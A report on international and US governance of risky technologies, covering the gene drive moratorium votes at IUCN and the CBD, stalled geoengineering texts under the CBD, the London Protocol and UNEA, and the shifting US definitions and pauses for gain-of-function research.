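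IUCN members in Abu Dhabi considered two motions. Motion 87, from IUCN's Council, proposed the policy on synthetic biology in conservation that members had ordered at their previous congress. The policy relied on judging each use individually. Motion 133 proposed a moratorium on the genetic engineering of wild species in natural ecosystems.

The text of Motion 133 that went to the final session, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), was milder than its title. It called on members to consider releases only if they did not involve modified wild organisms able to reproduce and spread in nature, including gene drive organisms and altered communities of microbes. It also called for contained research to continue, which answered the objection Oye raised in 2016. The draft included "precautionary deferment" as an alternative title.

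The moratorium would have lasted until the congress "formally votes to decide otherwise". Ending it, like adopting it, would have required a majority in both groups. Opponents had good reason to stop it at the first attempt, because it would have been hard to end and would not have expired on its own.

A working group had decided against merging the two motions, so the order of the votes became an issue. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 14 October 2025* (2025), Germany asked to delay the vote on Motion 87 until members could read the text of Motion 133, the moratorium. The chair ruled that the vote should go ahead. Some members challenged the ruling, but the members voted to uphold it and then approved Motion 87. IUCN therefore already had a policy on the subject when members voted on the moratorium the next day.

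When the congress reached Motion 133, Minderoo, an Australian member, tried to have it ruled out, arguing that it contradicted the Convention's 2018 decision and therefore broke IUCN's statutes. Some campaigners had welcomed that decision as close to a moratorium. The argument was legally weak, because asking governments to meet conditions before a release does not oblige anyone to allow releases. Members from Germany, Benin, Canada and Switzerland spoke against it, and the congress narrowly voted to close the debate. Members then approved all five amendments to Motion 133 but "narrowly rejected" the amended motion, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025).

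IUCN's *8th Sitting vote results* (2025) list Motion 133, the proposed moratorium, as not approved, and its *6th Sitting vote results* (2025) list Motion 87 as approved. The exact figures in circulation come from organisations that took sides. Beyond GM (2025), which favoured the moratorium, reported that it lost by one vote. Revive & Restore, which promotes biotechnology in conservation, put support for Motion 87 at 88%. The one-vote margin may apply to only one of the two voting groups, in which case the moratorium could have failed even though most of those voting supported it.

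If both figures are roughly right, many members must have voted for both motions. If half the voters backed the moratorium, 88% backed the policy and the same members voted on both days, then at least 38% supported both, because the two shares add up to 138%. These members treated case-by-case review and a temporary halt to releases as compatible. Opponents treated review as a replacement for the moratorium, and they needed only a bare majority in one group to block it.

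The margin was so small that almost any change could have altered the result, including a different order of votes or a few absent delegates. The defeat therefore cannot be attributed to any one argument or campaign. But the vote does show how much the setting matters, since a moratorium on releases came close to passing when consensus was not required and laboratory research was exempt.

### The two camps and their resources

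The moratorium had a wide range of supporters in 2025. Grist reported that Indigenous-led organisations and groups concerned with farming, beekeeping and biodiversity had lobbied IUCN for it. An ethics working group within the IUCN French Committee examined both motions in August and supported Motion 133. Beyond GM said many people saw the result as a betrayal of conservation's first principles. Like several of the moratoria that Herzog and Parson studied, this one could appeal both to people who object on principle and to people who worry mainly about irreversible mistakes.

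Opponents of a moratorium argued that a pause does not help a species in decline or a child with malaria, and that a general rule treats a drive against rats on one island like a drive that could cross a continent. Revive & Restore praised Motion 87 for its case-by-case approach. This argument is reasonable for interventions whose effects stay local, but less convincing for drives that can spread indefinitely, because the first approval may determine the outcome for every country the organism reaches.

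Gene drive researchers also organised their advocacy through the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, which has followed the subject from one meeting to the next. In its *CBD COP 16 Outcome statement* (2024), the network welcomed the new risk guidance because it allowed health benefits to be considered as well as risks. In its *IUCN WCC 2025 Outcome Statement* (2025), it described the result in Abu Dhabi as consistent with what governments had already agreed under the Convention. Each outcome became a precedent to cite at the next meeting. Third World Network, a group critical of the technology, complains that "commercial and vested interests" keep making unverified claims of benefits.

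In its announcement of the policy, IUCN thanked the German environment ministry and the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation for funding the work, and named the International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology as one of the facilitators. Critics can fairly ask whether a biotechnology body was a neutral choice. The German funding is weaker evidence of bias, since Germany was the member that asked to delay the vote on the policy.

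Money and lobbying probably helped opponents of a moratorium attend and prepare, but the African states' position better explains the outcome under the Convention. Those governments had their own reason to want malaria research to continue, and the consensus rule let them block a moratorium without persuading anyone else.

### From a halt to an action plan

Both organisations adopted case-by-case review instead of a moratorium. Under the Convention, this left each government to approve or refuse releases on its own territory. A single state can block a common restriction or approve a release that affects its neighbours.

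The dispute among parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity then shifted to how closely they should watch the technology. In 2018 they had agreed that "broad and regular horizon scanning", a standing search for new developments and their possible effects, was necessary. By 2024 they were divided over whether to continue it. That year they decided to set up a new expert group and started work on an action plan to help countries build skills and gain access to synthetic biology. Developing countries that want to use the technology have an obvious interest in such a plan, as do the technology's developers. In *CBD SBSTTA-28* (2026), a position paper for the talks to prepare for the next conference, the Outreach Network argued that countries needed this help "rather than additional assessments or dedicated horizon-scanning exercises".

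Those talks ended in August 2026 without agreement on the main points. In UN drafts, square brackets mark words that at least one party has not accepted. The draft decision forwarded by the Convention on Biological Diversity's scientific advisers had two alternative opening verbs, "[Adopts]" and "[Takes note of]". The word "voluntary" and a clause recognising the need for horizon scanning were also in brackets. Even with the strongest wording, the parties would have adopted a plan for spreading expertise, not a suspension of releases.

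The parties took up the draft in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. The conference ran a day over and ended on 31 October with nearly 50 decisions, including one on synthetic biology, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). That press release lists the subject but does not show which of the bracketed words were kept. The decision received little attention compared with the arguments over money, and the long list of key outcomes in Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) has no heading for synthetic biology.

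Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *CBD-COP17* (2026) describes how the Armenian presidency settled the most contested texts in Yerevan. After ministers consulted privately, the presidency proposed compromise wording, and the president declared it adopted when no one objected. To reach agreement, negotiators had deleted passages on transforming the world's economic and financial systems and on harmful subsidies.

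## Why geoengineering texts were withdrawn or never came into force

Governments have adopted several texts against some forms of geoengineering. A 2010 decision by the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity is not legally binding. A 2013 amendment to a treaty on dumping at sea would bind the states that accept it, but too few have done so for it to take effect. Switzerland later asked the United Nations for a study rather than a moratorium, but withdrew the request twice because governments with opposite aims objected to the same draft.

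### Reflecting sunlight and feeding plankton

Solar radiation modification would cool the Earth without removing greenhouse gases from the air. The most discussed method is to spray sulphur dioxide, calcium carbonate or a similar substance into the stratosphere, where the particles would scatter sunlight. Another is to add sea salt to low clouds over the ocean so that they reflect more light. Supporters say these methods could counter extreme heat fairly cheaply and quickly, according to Swissinfo's *Nations fail to back Swiss proposal to examine solar geoengineering tech*. The UN Environment Programme's 2025 note *Solar Radiation Modification* lists risks including weaker monsoons in South and East Asia and changes to the ozone layer. If the spraying stopped abruptly, temperatures would rise fast because the greenhouse gases would still be there.

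Ocean fertilisation is meant to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Ships add iron or another nutrient to seawater, which makes plankton bloom. The plankton absorb carbon dioxide, and some of the carbon sinks when they die. *Marine geoengineering*, a guide from the UN shipping agency IMO, warns that this may disrupt food webs and cause harmful algal blooms.

### What governments agreed in 2010

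Paragraph 8(w) of the 2010 decision, part of a long list of guidance on biodiversity and climate change, covers geoengineering. While the world has no effective system to regulate geoengineering, governments are to ensure that "no climate-related geo-engineering activities that may affect biodiversity take place" until there is "an adequate scientific basis on which to justify such activities" and the risks to nature and society have been properly considered. The parties exempted small scientific studies in "a controlled setting" if the researchers need specific data and first assess the possible harm.

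Read on its own, the paragraph is a moratorium because it specifies an activity to halt, an exemption and what would end the halt. Biermann and Gupta, in *A paradigm shift?*, call it a "de facto moratorium", and EnviroNews Nigeria used the same phrase in a report on campaigners who wanted the parties to go further.

In the opening words of paragraph 8, which apply to all the guidance beneath them, the parties only "[invite] Parties and other Governments, according to national circumstances and priorities" to consider that guidance. A government that considered it and then approved a large project would have followed the decision. *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity* (Hassan, 2024) describes the decision more cautiously, as an approach that discourages large-scale geoengineering.

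"De facto" is also a confusing label here because it usually means that an activity has stopped in practice without a rule requiring it, whereas the 2010 decision is a text that describes a halt but does not require one.

Even governments that follow the decision may disagree about when the moratorium ends. In November 2026, Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and other researchers argued that nobody can safely obtain the evidence needed to justify solar geoengineering. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) quotes one of them, the ecologist Wolfgang Cramer, who said that only full-scale deployment could show what the technology would do to the climate and ecosystems. If he is right, the first condition for lifting the moratorium can never be met, and the moratorium is in effect a ban. People who favour research read the same condition as a reason to collect the evidence.

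### An amendment 28 acceptances short

In 2008 the parties to the London Protocol, a 1996 treaty on dumping waste at sea, and to the older London Convention resolved that governments should not allow ocean fertilisation except for legitimate scientific research. In 2010 they passed a second resolution on how to judge which projects qualified. On 18 October 2013 the Protocol's parties adopted an amendment that would make this policy legally binding. The IMO expects the amendment to create a "science based, global, transparent and effective" system of control, which the biodiversity convention's parties had said in 2010 was missing.

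The amendment defines marine geoengineering broadly, as deliberate intervention in the marine environment that could cause harm, but it regulates only the techniques on an attached list, so far just ocean fertilisation. A government would have to forbid ocean fertilisation unless an assessment showed that the project was genuine research, which it could permit with conditions on monitoring and reporting.

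The amendment has no legal force until two thirds of the London Protocol's parties accept it. There are 55 parties, so 37 must accept. Dixon (2025), in *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025*, counted nine acceptances: Australia, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. The number was still nine in *Feeder Report 2026* (2026) from OSPAR, the commission that protects the north-east Atlantic.

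Britain was the first to accept the marine geoengineering amendment, in June 2016 (Maritime Professional, *UK First to Accept Marine Geoengineering Amendments*, 2016). There were nine acceptances in a little over nine years, or about one a year. At that rate, the 28 still needed would take until the 2050s. Three of the nine came in the year before Dixon's count, and if that pace continued, the amendment would take effect in about 2035.

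According to the IMO, the parties drew up a plan in 2025 to win more ratifications of both the protocol and the amendment. The two goals can conflict, because the amendment needs more acceptances as the protocol gains members. If five more states joined the protocol without accepting the amendment, the amendment would need 40 acceptances instead of 37.

Even after entry into force, the amendment would bind only the states that had accepted it. Governments that want to restrict marine geoengineering can do so through domestic law, and some have. Germany prohibits every form except ocean fertilisation for research, and the Netherlands passed a law in 2018 that applies the amendment's assessment rules. A state that wants the industry to grow has no reason to accept the amendment. The parties disagree about whether commercial projects to remove carbon dioxide at sea are appropriate at all, according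 to Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025).

Another amendment to the same protocol suggests that the high threshold is only part of the explanation. In 2009 the parties agreed to let countries export carbon dioxide for storage under the seabed. That amendment also needs 37 acceptances, and by November 2025 it had 15. But in 2019 the parties allowed countries to apply it provisionally. By Dixon's count, twelve had filed the necessary declarations, and ten bilateral agreements were in place. Two countries can trade carbon dioxide without the other parties taking part. But if only willing countries applied a restriction provisionally, it would change almost nothing, because it would not cover the other countries where companies want to work.

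While the amendment lacked the acceptances it needed to enter into force, the industry moved to techniques that the amendment does not list. Early companies focused on ocean fertilisation. Newer ones add alkaline minerals to seawater so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide, or grow seaweed and sink it. OSPAR reports more than fifty start-ups worldwide by 2025, about twice as many as in 2020. Some sell carbon credits before they have shown that their method works. The parties have considered adding four techniques to the list, including mineral addition and marine cloud brightening, but they disagree about whether they can change the list before the amendment is in force.

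In the meantime, they issue statements. In 2023 they repeated that governments should defer marine geoengineering other than legitimate research, and in 2025 they expressed concern about the growing number of private projects. Without a binding international rule, there are in practice only resolutions that governments may follow or ignore, plus national law where it exists.

### Switzerland's first attempt, 2019

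The UN Environment Assembly includes all 193 UN member states. At its March 2019 meeting, Switzerland and ten other countries proposed that the UN Environment Programme assess the science of geoengineering and possible ways to govern it. The draft covered both solar radiation modification and carbon dioxide removal.

The United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition. They wanted the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific panel, to handle the subject and feared a broader study would lead to restrictions. According to Olaf Corry, a political scientist who watched the talks, the sponsors agreed to reduce the study to a compilation of existing information, delete a line about the lack of international control and name the IPCC as the primary forum. The opponents then put the whole text in brackets and called it premature.

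The short commentaries in *Perspectives on the UNEA resolution*, by Corry, Möller and colleagues, disagree about who stopped the last compromise. Matthias Honegger, who observed the talks in Nairobi, thought the United States was ready to support a final, much shorter version. Switzerland had removed the reference to the precautionary principle from that version, and the European Union refused to drop the reference. Duncan McLaren, another observer, wrote that the opponents had rejected every attempt at compromise. These accounts of the last day cannot both be right, but in either case the United States would not sign a text containing the principle that the European Union insisted on.

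Several commentators blamed the failure of the first Swiss draft on the decision to combine two very different technologies, carbon dioxide removal and solar radiation modification. Joshua Horton thought that a separate resolution on carbon dioxide removal might well have passed. Switzerland's next draft covered only solar radiation modification. It also failed, so the combination was probably not the main obstacle.

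### The 2024 draft and three incompatible demands

Switzerland's second draft went to the Assembly in February 2024. Its main request was for a scientific expert group and a report on the state of the science, who was active in the field, the possible risks and benefits, and the ethical questions (Chatterjee 2024, *Solar Radiation Modification resolution withdrawn at UNEA-6*). It contained no moratorium or other restriction. Some journalists described it as a call for more research, but the Swiss ambassador, Felix Wertli, told Swissinfo that the sponsors had only intended to gather information and make it accessible, never to propose a research programme.

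The other governments wanted different things from it:

| Group | What it wanted | What it opposed |
|---|---|---|
| African Group, with support from Mexico, Colombia, Fiji, Pakistan and Vanuatu | A reference to non-use, and information on risks gathered under the UN Environment Programme | Any assessment of benefits |
| European Union | The precautionary principle, a focus on risks and a study of possible restrictions | Leaving the work to climate scientists alone |
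| United States and Saudi Arabia, often with Japan | A strictly scientific assessment of risks and benefits by existing climate bodies | References to non-use or to existing moratoria |

The draft lost support before the Assembly opened. Guinea and Senegal, two of the original sponsors, withdrew at a preparatory meeting, after which no African country supported the draft. The African Group, led by Djibouti, said the technology posed "severe and maybe even existential risks". It asked for the text to mention a 2023 decision by African environment ministers that called for a global non-use mechanism. Mexico, a sponsor in 2019, now wanted the text to cite the 2010 decision as a moratorium and to condemn experiments done without a state's consent. Between the 2019 Assembly and this one, a small American company had launched sulphur-carrying balloons from Mexican territory without asking the government.

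The United States and Saudi Arabia refused to let the text mention non-use or moratoria. They also argued that a report limited to risks would prejudge the answer, and India and Japan agreed. The African Group saw a report that included benefits as a first step towards acceptance. For similar reasons, governments disagreed about who should do the work. The United States wanted the World Climate Research Programme, an international network of climate scientists, to do it. Other delegations objected that the programme had little expertise in law, ethics or security, and that a leading researcher on solar geoengineering co-chaired its project on the subject.

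Switzerland revised the draft repeatedly over ten days, and delegations returned each version with new additions, deletions and brackets. The African Group suggested a repository to which governments and others could submit information, but the United States and India opposed the broad range of topics it would cover. The last compromise offered was to explore whether a repository was needed. That also failed, because delegations did not trust each other over who would supply the information and what the repository might lead to. Schonhardt (2024) reported in *Solar geoengineering proposal withdrawn at UN summit* that Switzerland withdrew the draft on 29 February.

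The African Group and its allies probably most wanted a text on non-use and least wanted a neutral scientific report, while the United States and Saudi Arabia probably had the opposite preferences. Both sides would then have ranked having no text second. Because the Assembly works by consensus, each could block the other's version with little to lose, and withdrawal was the only outcome that neither had a strong reason to resist.

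The United States may even have preferred to have no text. Its delegates said early on that they saw no need for the resolution, and the World Climate Research Programme could continue without one. Some campaigners were content too. OceanCare's *Need for Global Ban on Solar Geoengineering* (2024) praised the withdrawal for preventing the technology from gaining further legitimacy. Countries without their own research programmes lost out, as Switzerland had hoped to give them better access to information.

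Biermann and Gupta, who support a non-use agreement, suggest taking the matter to the UN General Assembly, where countries of the Global South hold a majority. A resolution there could pass despite American opposition. But General Assembly resolutions generally do not bind states either, so the result might be another text like the one from 2010.

### No draft in 2025

Nobody submitted a draft on solar geoengineering to the next Assembly, in December 2025. Governments agreed on 11 resolutions and three decisions on other subjects, according to the UN (2025). Hassan and Thompson (2025), in *UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM*, found that solar geoengineering was instead being discussed in corridors and at side events. They work for an organisation that promotes public deliberation about the technology, and they went to Nairobi to listen to civil society and youth groups, many of them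 African. Some wanted non-use or a moratorium, while others worried that refusing to discuss the subject would leave the decision to more powerful countries. Their account is a reason not to treat the African Group's position as the view of all Africans, although people who seek out such an organisation may be unusually keen to discuss the technology.

The next Assembly meets in December 2027, according to Power Shift Africa's *UNEA7*. The UN Environment Programme has already published some of what Switzerland wanted, without instruction from the Assembly. Its 2025 note summarised the science, the funding and the ethical disputes. Its May 2026 working paper concluded that solar radiation modification is not currently a viable response to climate change, but that continued research under globally coordinated oversight would be prudent.

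Wewerinke-Singh and her colleagues attacked that conclusion in November. They argue that international law requires states to hold back until there is evidence that the risks are acceptable, and that this rules out outdoor experiments as well as deployment. Both sides now invoke precaution, one to justify research and the other to forbid it. Warming has made the dispute more urgent. A draft decision at that month's UN climate conference in Antalya, which governments did not adopt, acknowledged that temperatures would probably pass the 1.5-degree limit within a few years. Research supporters treat the prospect of passing the limit as a reason to study every option. Their opponents answer that reflecting sunlight would hide the warming and make it easier to keep burning fossil fuels.

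Other discussions take place in private. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a gathering of researchers, advocates and funders.

### Whether the field is open

These failures arguably leave companies and individual governments free to proceed. UNEP estimates that funding for solar geoengineering research grew from about $35 million in 2010–2014 to more than $110 million in 2020–2024, including $31 million in 2024. It also lists $75 million from a British government research agency and over $100 million from private donors. More than 98% of the funding goes to institutions in rich countries. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, sees states and companies increasingly seeking a strategic advantage while governance lags.

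Some of the newer funding for geoengineering comes from investors who expect a return. Stardust, an Israeli-American start-up, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop reflective particles and the equipment to disperse them, and hopes to sell the system to governments. A company with only one product would have to close if it abandoned the work, whereas a university can drop an experiment and continue its other research.

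The opposite reading is that the 2010 decision and public opposition still hold the technology back. The best evidence is Harvard's cancelled experiment. Researchers there planned to send a balloon about 20 kilometres up, release up to two kilograms of calcium carbonate and measure how the particles behaved. The first flight, planned for 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested the equipment and released nothing. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected. The project's advisory committee recommended a delay, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the launch. Harvard ended the project in March 2024, a few weeks after the talks in Nairobi.

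Public opposition explains the end of Harvard's balloon experiment better than the 2010 decision does. No government ordered Harvard to stop, and the decision exempts small studies in controlled settings, although an open-air balloon may not qualify. In Cornwall, in south-west England, Planetary Technologies ran a trial that added alkaline material to the sea. The proposal for a follow-up was similarly withdrawn after local people raised concerns.

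The decision may still matter indirectly, because opponents can cite it. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity reaffirmed it in 2016 and 2024, and Mexico, which had by then banned solar geoengineering experiments on its territory, relied on it in Nairobi. Campaigners also continue to press for stronger language, and the HOME Alliance (2026) called on governments to reject marine geoengineering at the Antalya conference. But the decision seems to have little force of its own. If it had more, governments would presumably refer to it when they refused permits, and SRM360 found none that had acted on it.

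Public opposition mainly restrains researchers who announce their plans, need a host community and care about their university's reputation. The company that flew balloons in Mexico did not announce its plans, and the government banned such experiments only afterwards. Opposition may therefore restrain the most transparent projects most and leave the experiments to people who publish less.

Nobody has yet deployed solar geoengineering on a scale that would change the climate, but this is weak evidence of strong restraint, because the technology is not ready. The Swiss drafts would have made little difference because they proposed reports, and their withdrawal removed no barrier to private projects. The London Protocol amendment's failure to enter into force is a greater loss, since it would have legally required the states that accepted it to stop commercial ocean fertilisation. However,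 most of the start-ups now working at sea use methods that the amendment does not yet cover.

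## How disputed definitions weakened and delayed pauses on gain-of-function research

Both narrow and broad definitions have caused trouble for US pauses on gain-of-function research. When officials named a few viruses, people argued over experiments that fell just outside the definition. Officials stopped tuberculosis work that laboratories had done for decades when they described dangerous results in general terms.

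The phrase "gain of function" is itself part of the problem, because organisms gain new or stronger abilities through natural mutations all the time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a report for members of Congress, the phrase entered policy debates in 2011, when people began to use it for two experiments on bird flu.

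### The flu researchers' voluntary pause

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had funded both experiments. The scientists had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals. About 60% of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died, but the virus rarely spread between people. Supporters said the work would show how the virus might adapt to humans, which would help vaccine makers prepare. Critics feared that a modified virus would escape or that someone would use the published results to make a weapon.

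In January 2012, leading flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, much as biologists had paused recombinant DNA work in the 1970s. They wanted to give governments and the public time to discuss the risks. There was little doubt about what the pause covered, since it concerned one virus, one kind of result and a small group of laboratories. It was harder to decide when the pause should end. Sixty days passed without new rules, and the researchers continued the pause until January 2013. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that in February 2013 the US government released new policies for work on H5N1 and other dangerous agents.

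### The funding pause of 2014

The next pause covered more viruses and was harder to apply. In October 2014, after a series of unrelated accidents in government laboratories, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) stopped new funding for some experiments on influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe lung diseases. The pause applied to experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals or better able to spread among them through the air. Tests on natural strains could continue unless scientists expected the same result.

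To decide whether the pause covered a project, a grant officer could look up the virus but had to predict the result of the research. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it believed the pause covered. In all, the pause stopped 21 projects. An agency head could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security, and NIH exempted ten of the 21, five on influenza and five on MERS.

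The pause's wording covered some MERS research that it was not meant to stop. Some researchers needed a mouse that could catch MERS to test drugs and vaccines. Because a mouse is a mammal, their work fell under the pause, which OSTP had intended to help prevent the next pandemic. Exemptions corrected the mistake, but they also allowed almost half of the stopped projects to resume while the pause was formally in force, leaving eleven on hold by the end.

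OSTP had promised to use the pause to weigh the risks and benefits of the research. A federal advisory board delivered its recommendations in May 2016, and OSTP issued guidance in January 2017. In December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, published a review framework. NIH then lifted the pause, which had lasted a little over three years.

Under the framework, a department panel had to review a project before the department funded it if scientists could reasonably expect the work to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". The framework exempted disease surveillance and the preparation of vaccine strains. As with gene drives, case-by-case review replaced the moratorium, but the Congressional Research Service found that no other agency had developed a review process under the 2017 guidance.

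### The argument over the Wuhan experiments

The dispute over a study of bat coronaviruses shows how much depended on the word "enhanced". In 2014 NIH funded EcoHealth Alliance, a US non-profit, for the study, which included work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Researchers there altered a bat virus and found that the altered versions could infect human cells. After the COVID-19 pandemic began, critics said that the 2014 pause should have stopped this work and that the department should later have reviewed it under the 2017 framework.

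Others replied that the original bat virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not enhanced its ability to spread. NIH reportedly concluded that the project met neither the 2014 nor the 2017 criteria. Both sides could defend their reading because the pause did not specify which comparison mattered. The altered versions gained nothing if the test was whether a virus could infect human cells at all. If it was how severe an illness they might cause, nobody knew the answer in advance, and scientists could reasonably disagree about the likely result.

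NIH was also deciding whether a pause applied to work it was funding, so critics had reason to distrust its answer. The dispute over the definition does not show where the pandemic came from. In December 2024, the Republican majority on a House subcommittee called a laboratory accident likely, while the Democratic minority said a natural origin remained equally possible.

### The policy that missed its start by a day

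The pandemic put pressure on the government to widen its reviews. Virologists feared that 2023 recommendations would cover studies of common-cold viruses and herpesviruses, according to The Dispatch's *New U.S. Rules for Dangerous Pathogen Research, Explained*. OSTP published its policy in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes the policy as broader than the existing rules but narrower than the earlier proposal.

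The drafters tried to fix the definition. They replaced "gain of function" with "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" because the older term was somewhat vague, as Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2024) explained. They also replaced a short list of dangerous pathogens with broader categories and gave more detail about the experiments that would need attention, according to ASCP's *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for stricter controls, gave the result an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways", though he regretted that the public would not get details of risky projects.

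OSTP allowed a year to prepare for its 2024 policy, which was due to start on 6 May 2025. Universities wrote procedures and prepared their staff. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). He accused the previous administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight, and gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy.

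The order also required agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the new policy was complete. They had to end funding for such research altogether in countries of concern, such as China, and in countries without adequate oversight. Agency heads could make exceptions to the suspension but had to report each one to OSTP for review. The president set aside a review policy and ordered a halt, the opposite of what officials and delegates had done in the earlier cases.

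### What governed research in between

The 120-day deadline for the new policy passed on 2 September 2025. The White House released the policy, dated 20 July 2026, on 28 July, almost eleven months late. In the meantime, the rules for an experiment depended on who paid for it, which organism it involved and whether someone considered it "dangerous".

On 7 May 2025, NIH announced that it would accept no new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. It also withdrew its instructions for applying the 2024 policy, as Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) recounts. Two days later, no other federal agency had told its grant holders what to do. In June, NIH issued a notice, which the University of Maine passed on to its researchers, saying that it would end support for projects in the foreign countries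 that the order described and suspend all others that met the definition. Grant holders had until 30 June to review their own work.

Research outside the definition of "dangerous" had no clear set of rules. The 2024 policy would have superseded policies from 2012, 2014 and 2017, but the president ordered its replacement before it took effect. In July 2025 the Congressional Research Service (2025) still found it unclear whether the older policies governed research that the 2024 policy would have covered. A university could follow the old rules, the procedures it had just written for the 2024 policy, or both.

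The order did not change the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates who may possess, use and transfer certain listed agents and toxins, regardless of who funds the work. It also left general guidance on laboratory safety in place. Private research on unlisted organisms remained largely free of federal oversight.

Another transition under the same order was simpler. The order gave OSTP 90 days to replace rules on screening purchases of synthetic DNA. NIH did not issue guidance on the replacement until November 2026, and the first compliance date is in July 2027. But NIH is keeping its earlier requirements in force until the new ones fully apply, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes. Laboratories that buy DNA therefore know which rules to follow even if the replacement is delayed.

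The uncertainty disrupted infectious disease research within weeks. In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) wrote to NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, on behalf of 40 organisations. It reported that NIH had suspended dozens of grants and stopped experiments that had been standard in tuberculosis research for more than 40 years (ASM, 2025). ASM also cited reports that agencies and their staff disagreed about what the order meant. The signatories opposed the suspensions, so their account is partisan, but a stop-work order is easy to verify and they had little reason to invent one.

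### Four definitions and one flu vaccine

A definition of gain-of-function research can list organisms or describe experimental results. A list is easy to check. For example, The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* describes a September 2014 policy on research that others might misuse, which covered 15 named pathogens. But a list includes only the pathogens its writers thought of, and nobody could have listed the virus that causes COVID-19 before 2019. A definition based on results can cover an unknown virus, but someone has to predict the results, and experiments sometimes make a pathogen more dangerous unintentionally.

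US policy has moved steadily from the first approach towards the second. A laboratory might use a federal grant to prepare a seasonal flu strain for vaccine production. The strain has to grow well in chicken eggs, because manufacturers use them to grow much of the world's flu vaccine.

| | 2014 funding pause | 2024 policy | 2025 order | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Broad categories of dangerous agents, and any pathogen with pandemic potential | Any infectious agent or toxin that can cause disease | Any biological agent that can harm living things, food, materials or natural resources |
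| Results | More harm or easier airborne spread in mammals | Misuse risks such as drug resistance; for pandemic pathogens, more spread, harm or immune evasion in people | Seven outcomes, if the work could have "significant societal consequences" | Nearly the same seven, if the work could have "significant negative societal consequences" |
| Link to the result | Scientists reasonably expect it | Scientists reasonably expect it | The work seeks or achieves it | The work seeks it, achieves it or has a substantial risk of achieving it |
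| Effect | No new federal money, with exemptions | Review and oversight | Suspension, with exceptions | Funding ban, with review of "potential" cases |
| Flu vaccine strain | Outside | Outside | Probably outside, but arguable | Probably outside; review if experts see a real risk |

Ordinary seasonal flu was on the 2014 list, but work to make it grow better in eggs could continue because nobody expects that change to make the virus more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The work could also continue under the 2024 policy, because seasonal flu is not among the most dangerous agents and the laboratory does not expect to produce a strain with greater pandemic potential.

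The 2025 order is less clear. Its seven outcomes are greater harm, weaker immunity or vaccine protection, resistance to treatment or detection, greater stability or spread, a change in the hosts or tissues that an agent infects, greater susceptibility in people, and the re-creation of an extinct agent. Adapting a virus to eggs arguably changes the hosts it infects. The laboratory would then have to show that its work could not have "significant societal consequences", a phrase the White House did not define. Most scientists would probably agree that the work could not. But an institution that broke the rules could lose its federal life-science grants for up to five years, so a cautious administrator had good reason to stop the work before asking whether the order covered it.

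The Congressional Research Service noted that the order's seven outcomes resemble the ones that earlier policies had used to identify research open to misuse. Those policies required extra oversight for matching projects, so an overly broad list would delay some of them by sending them to a committee. The order suspended matching projects instead, which meant that the same breadth could stop a laboratory's main project. That breadth may explain the tuberculosis cases, since research on how bacteria resist drugs comes close to one of the seven outcomes even when its purpose is to find better drugs.

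The United States Government (2026) describes its policy as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. UCLA (2026) told its researchers that the policy applies to all biological agents in life sciences research, but the drafters narrowed it in other ways. They defined the consequences that matter, with examples such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. They also stated that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products, and added a footnote about weighing the benefits of vaccines and similar countermeasures against the possible harm. The ban should therefore not cover the flu strain.

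The drafters created a second category below the banned one, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which an agency may fund after an independent panel has reviewed it. The policy has three levels. Research with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome gets no money, research with a "non-trivial likelihood" of one goes to the panel, and research where the outcome is possible but highly unlikely goes ahead. The policy doesn't define any of these levels numerically. Two experts who both put the chance of a listed outcome at 5% could therefore disagree about whether the experiment is legal to fund, because one considers 5% non-trivial and the other considers it substantial.

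The text is also confusing about plans for reducing risk. A researcher needs such a plan before a potentially dangerous project can receive money, but elsewhere the drafters wrote that the plan is not a way to allow dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. Read literally, this excludes the projects that the panel exists to approve. The drafters presumably meant that a plan must change the experiment until it is no longer dangerous, but university lawyers have to follow the wording as it stands.

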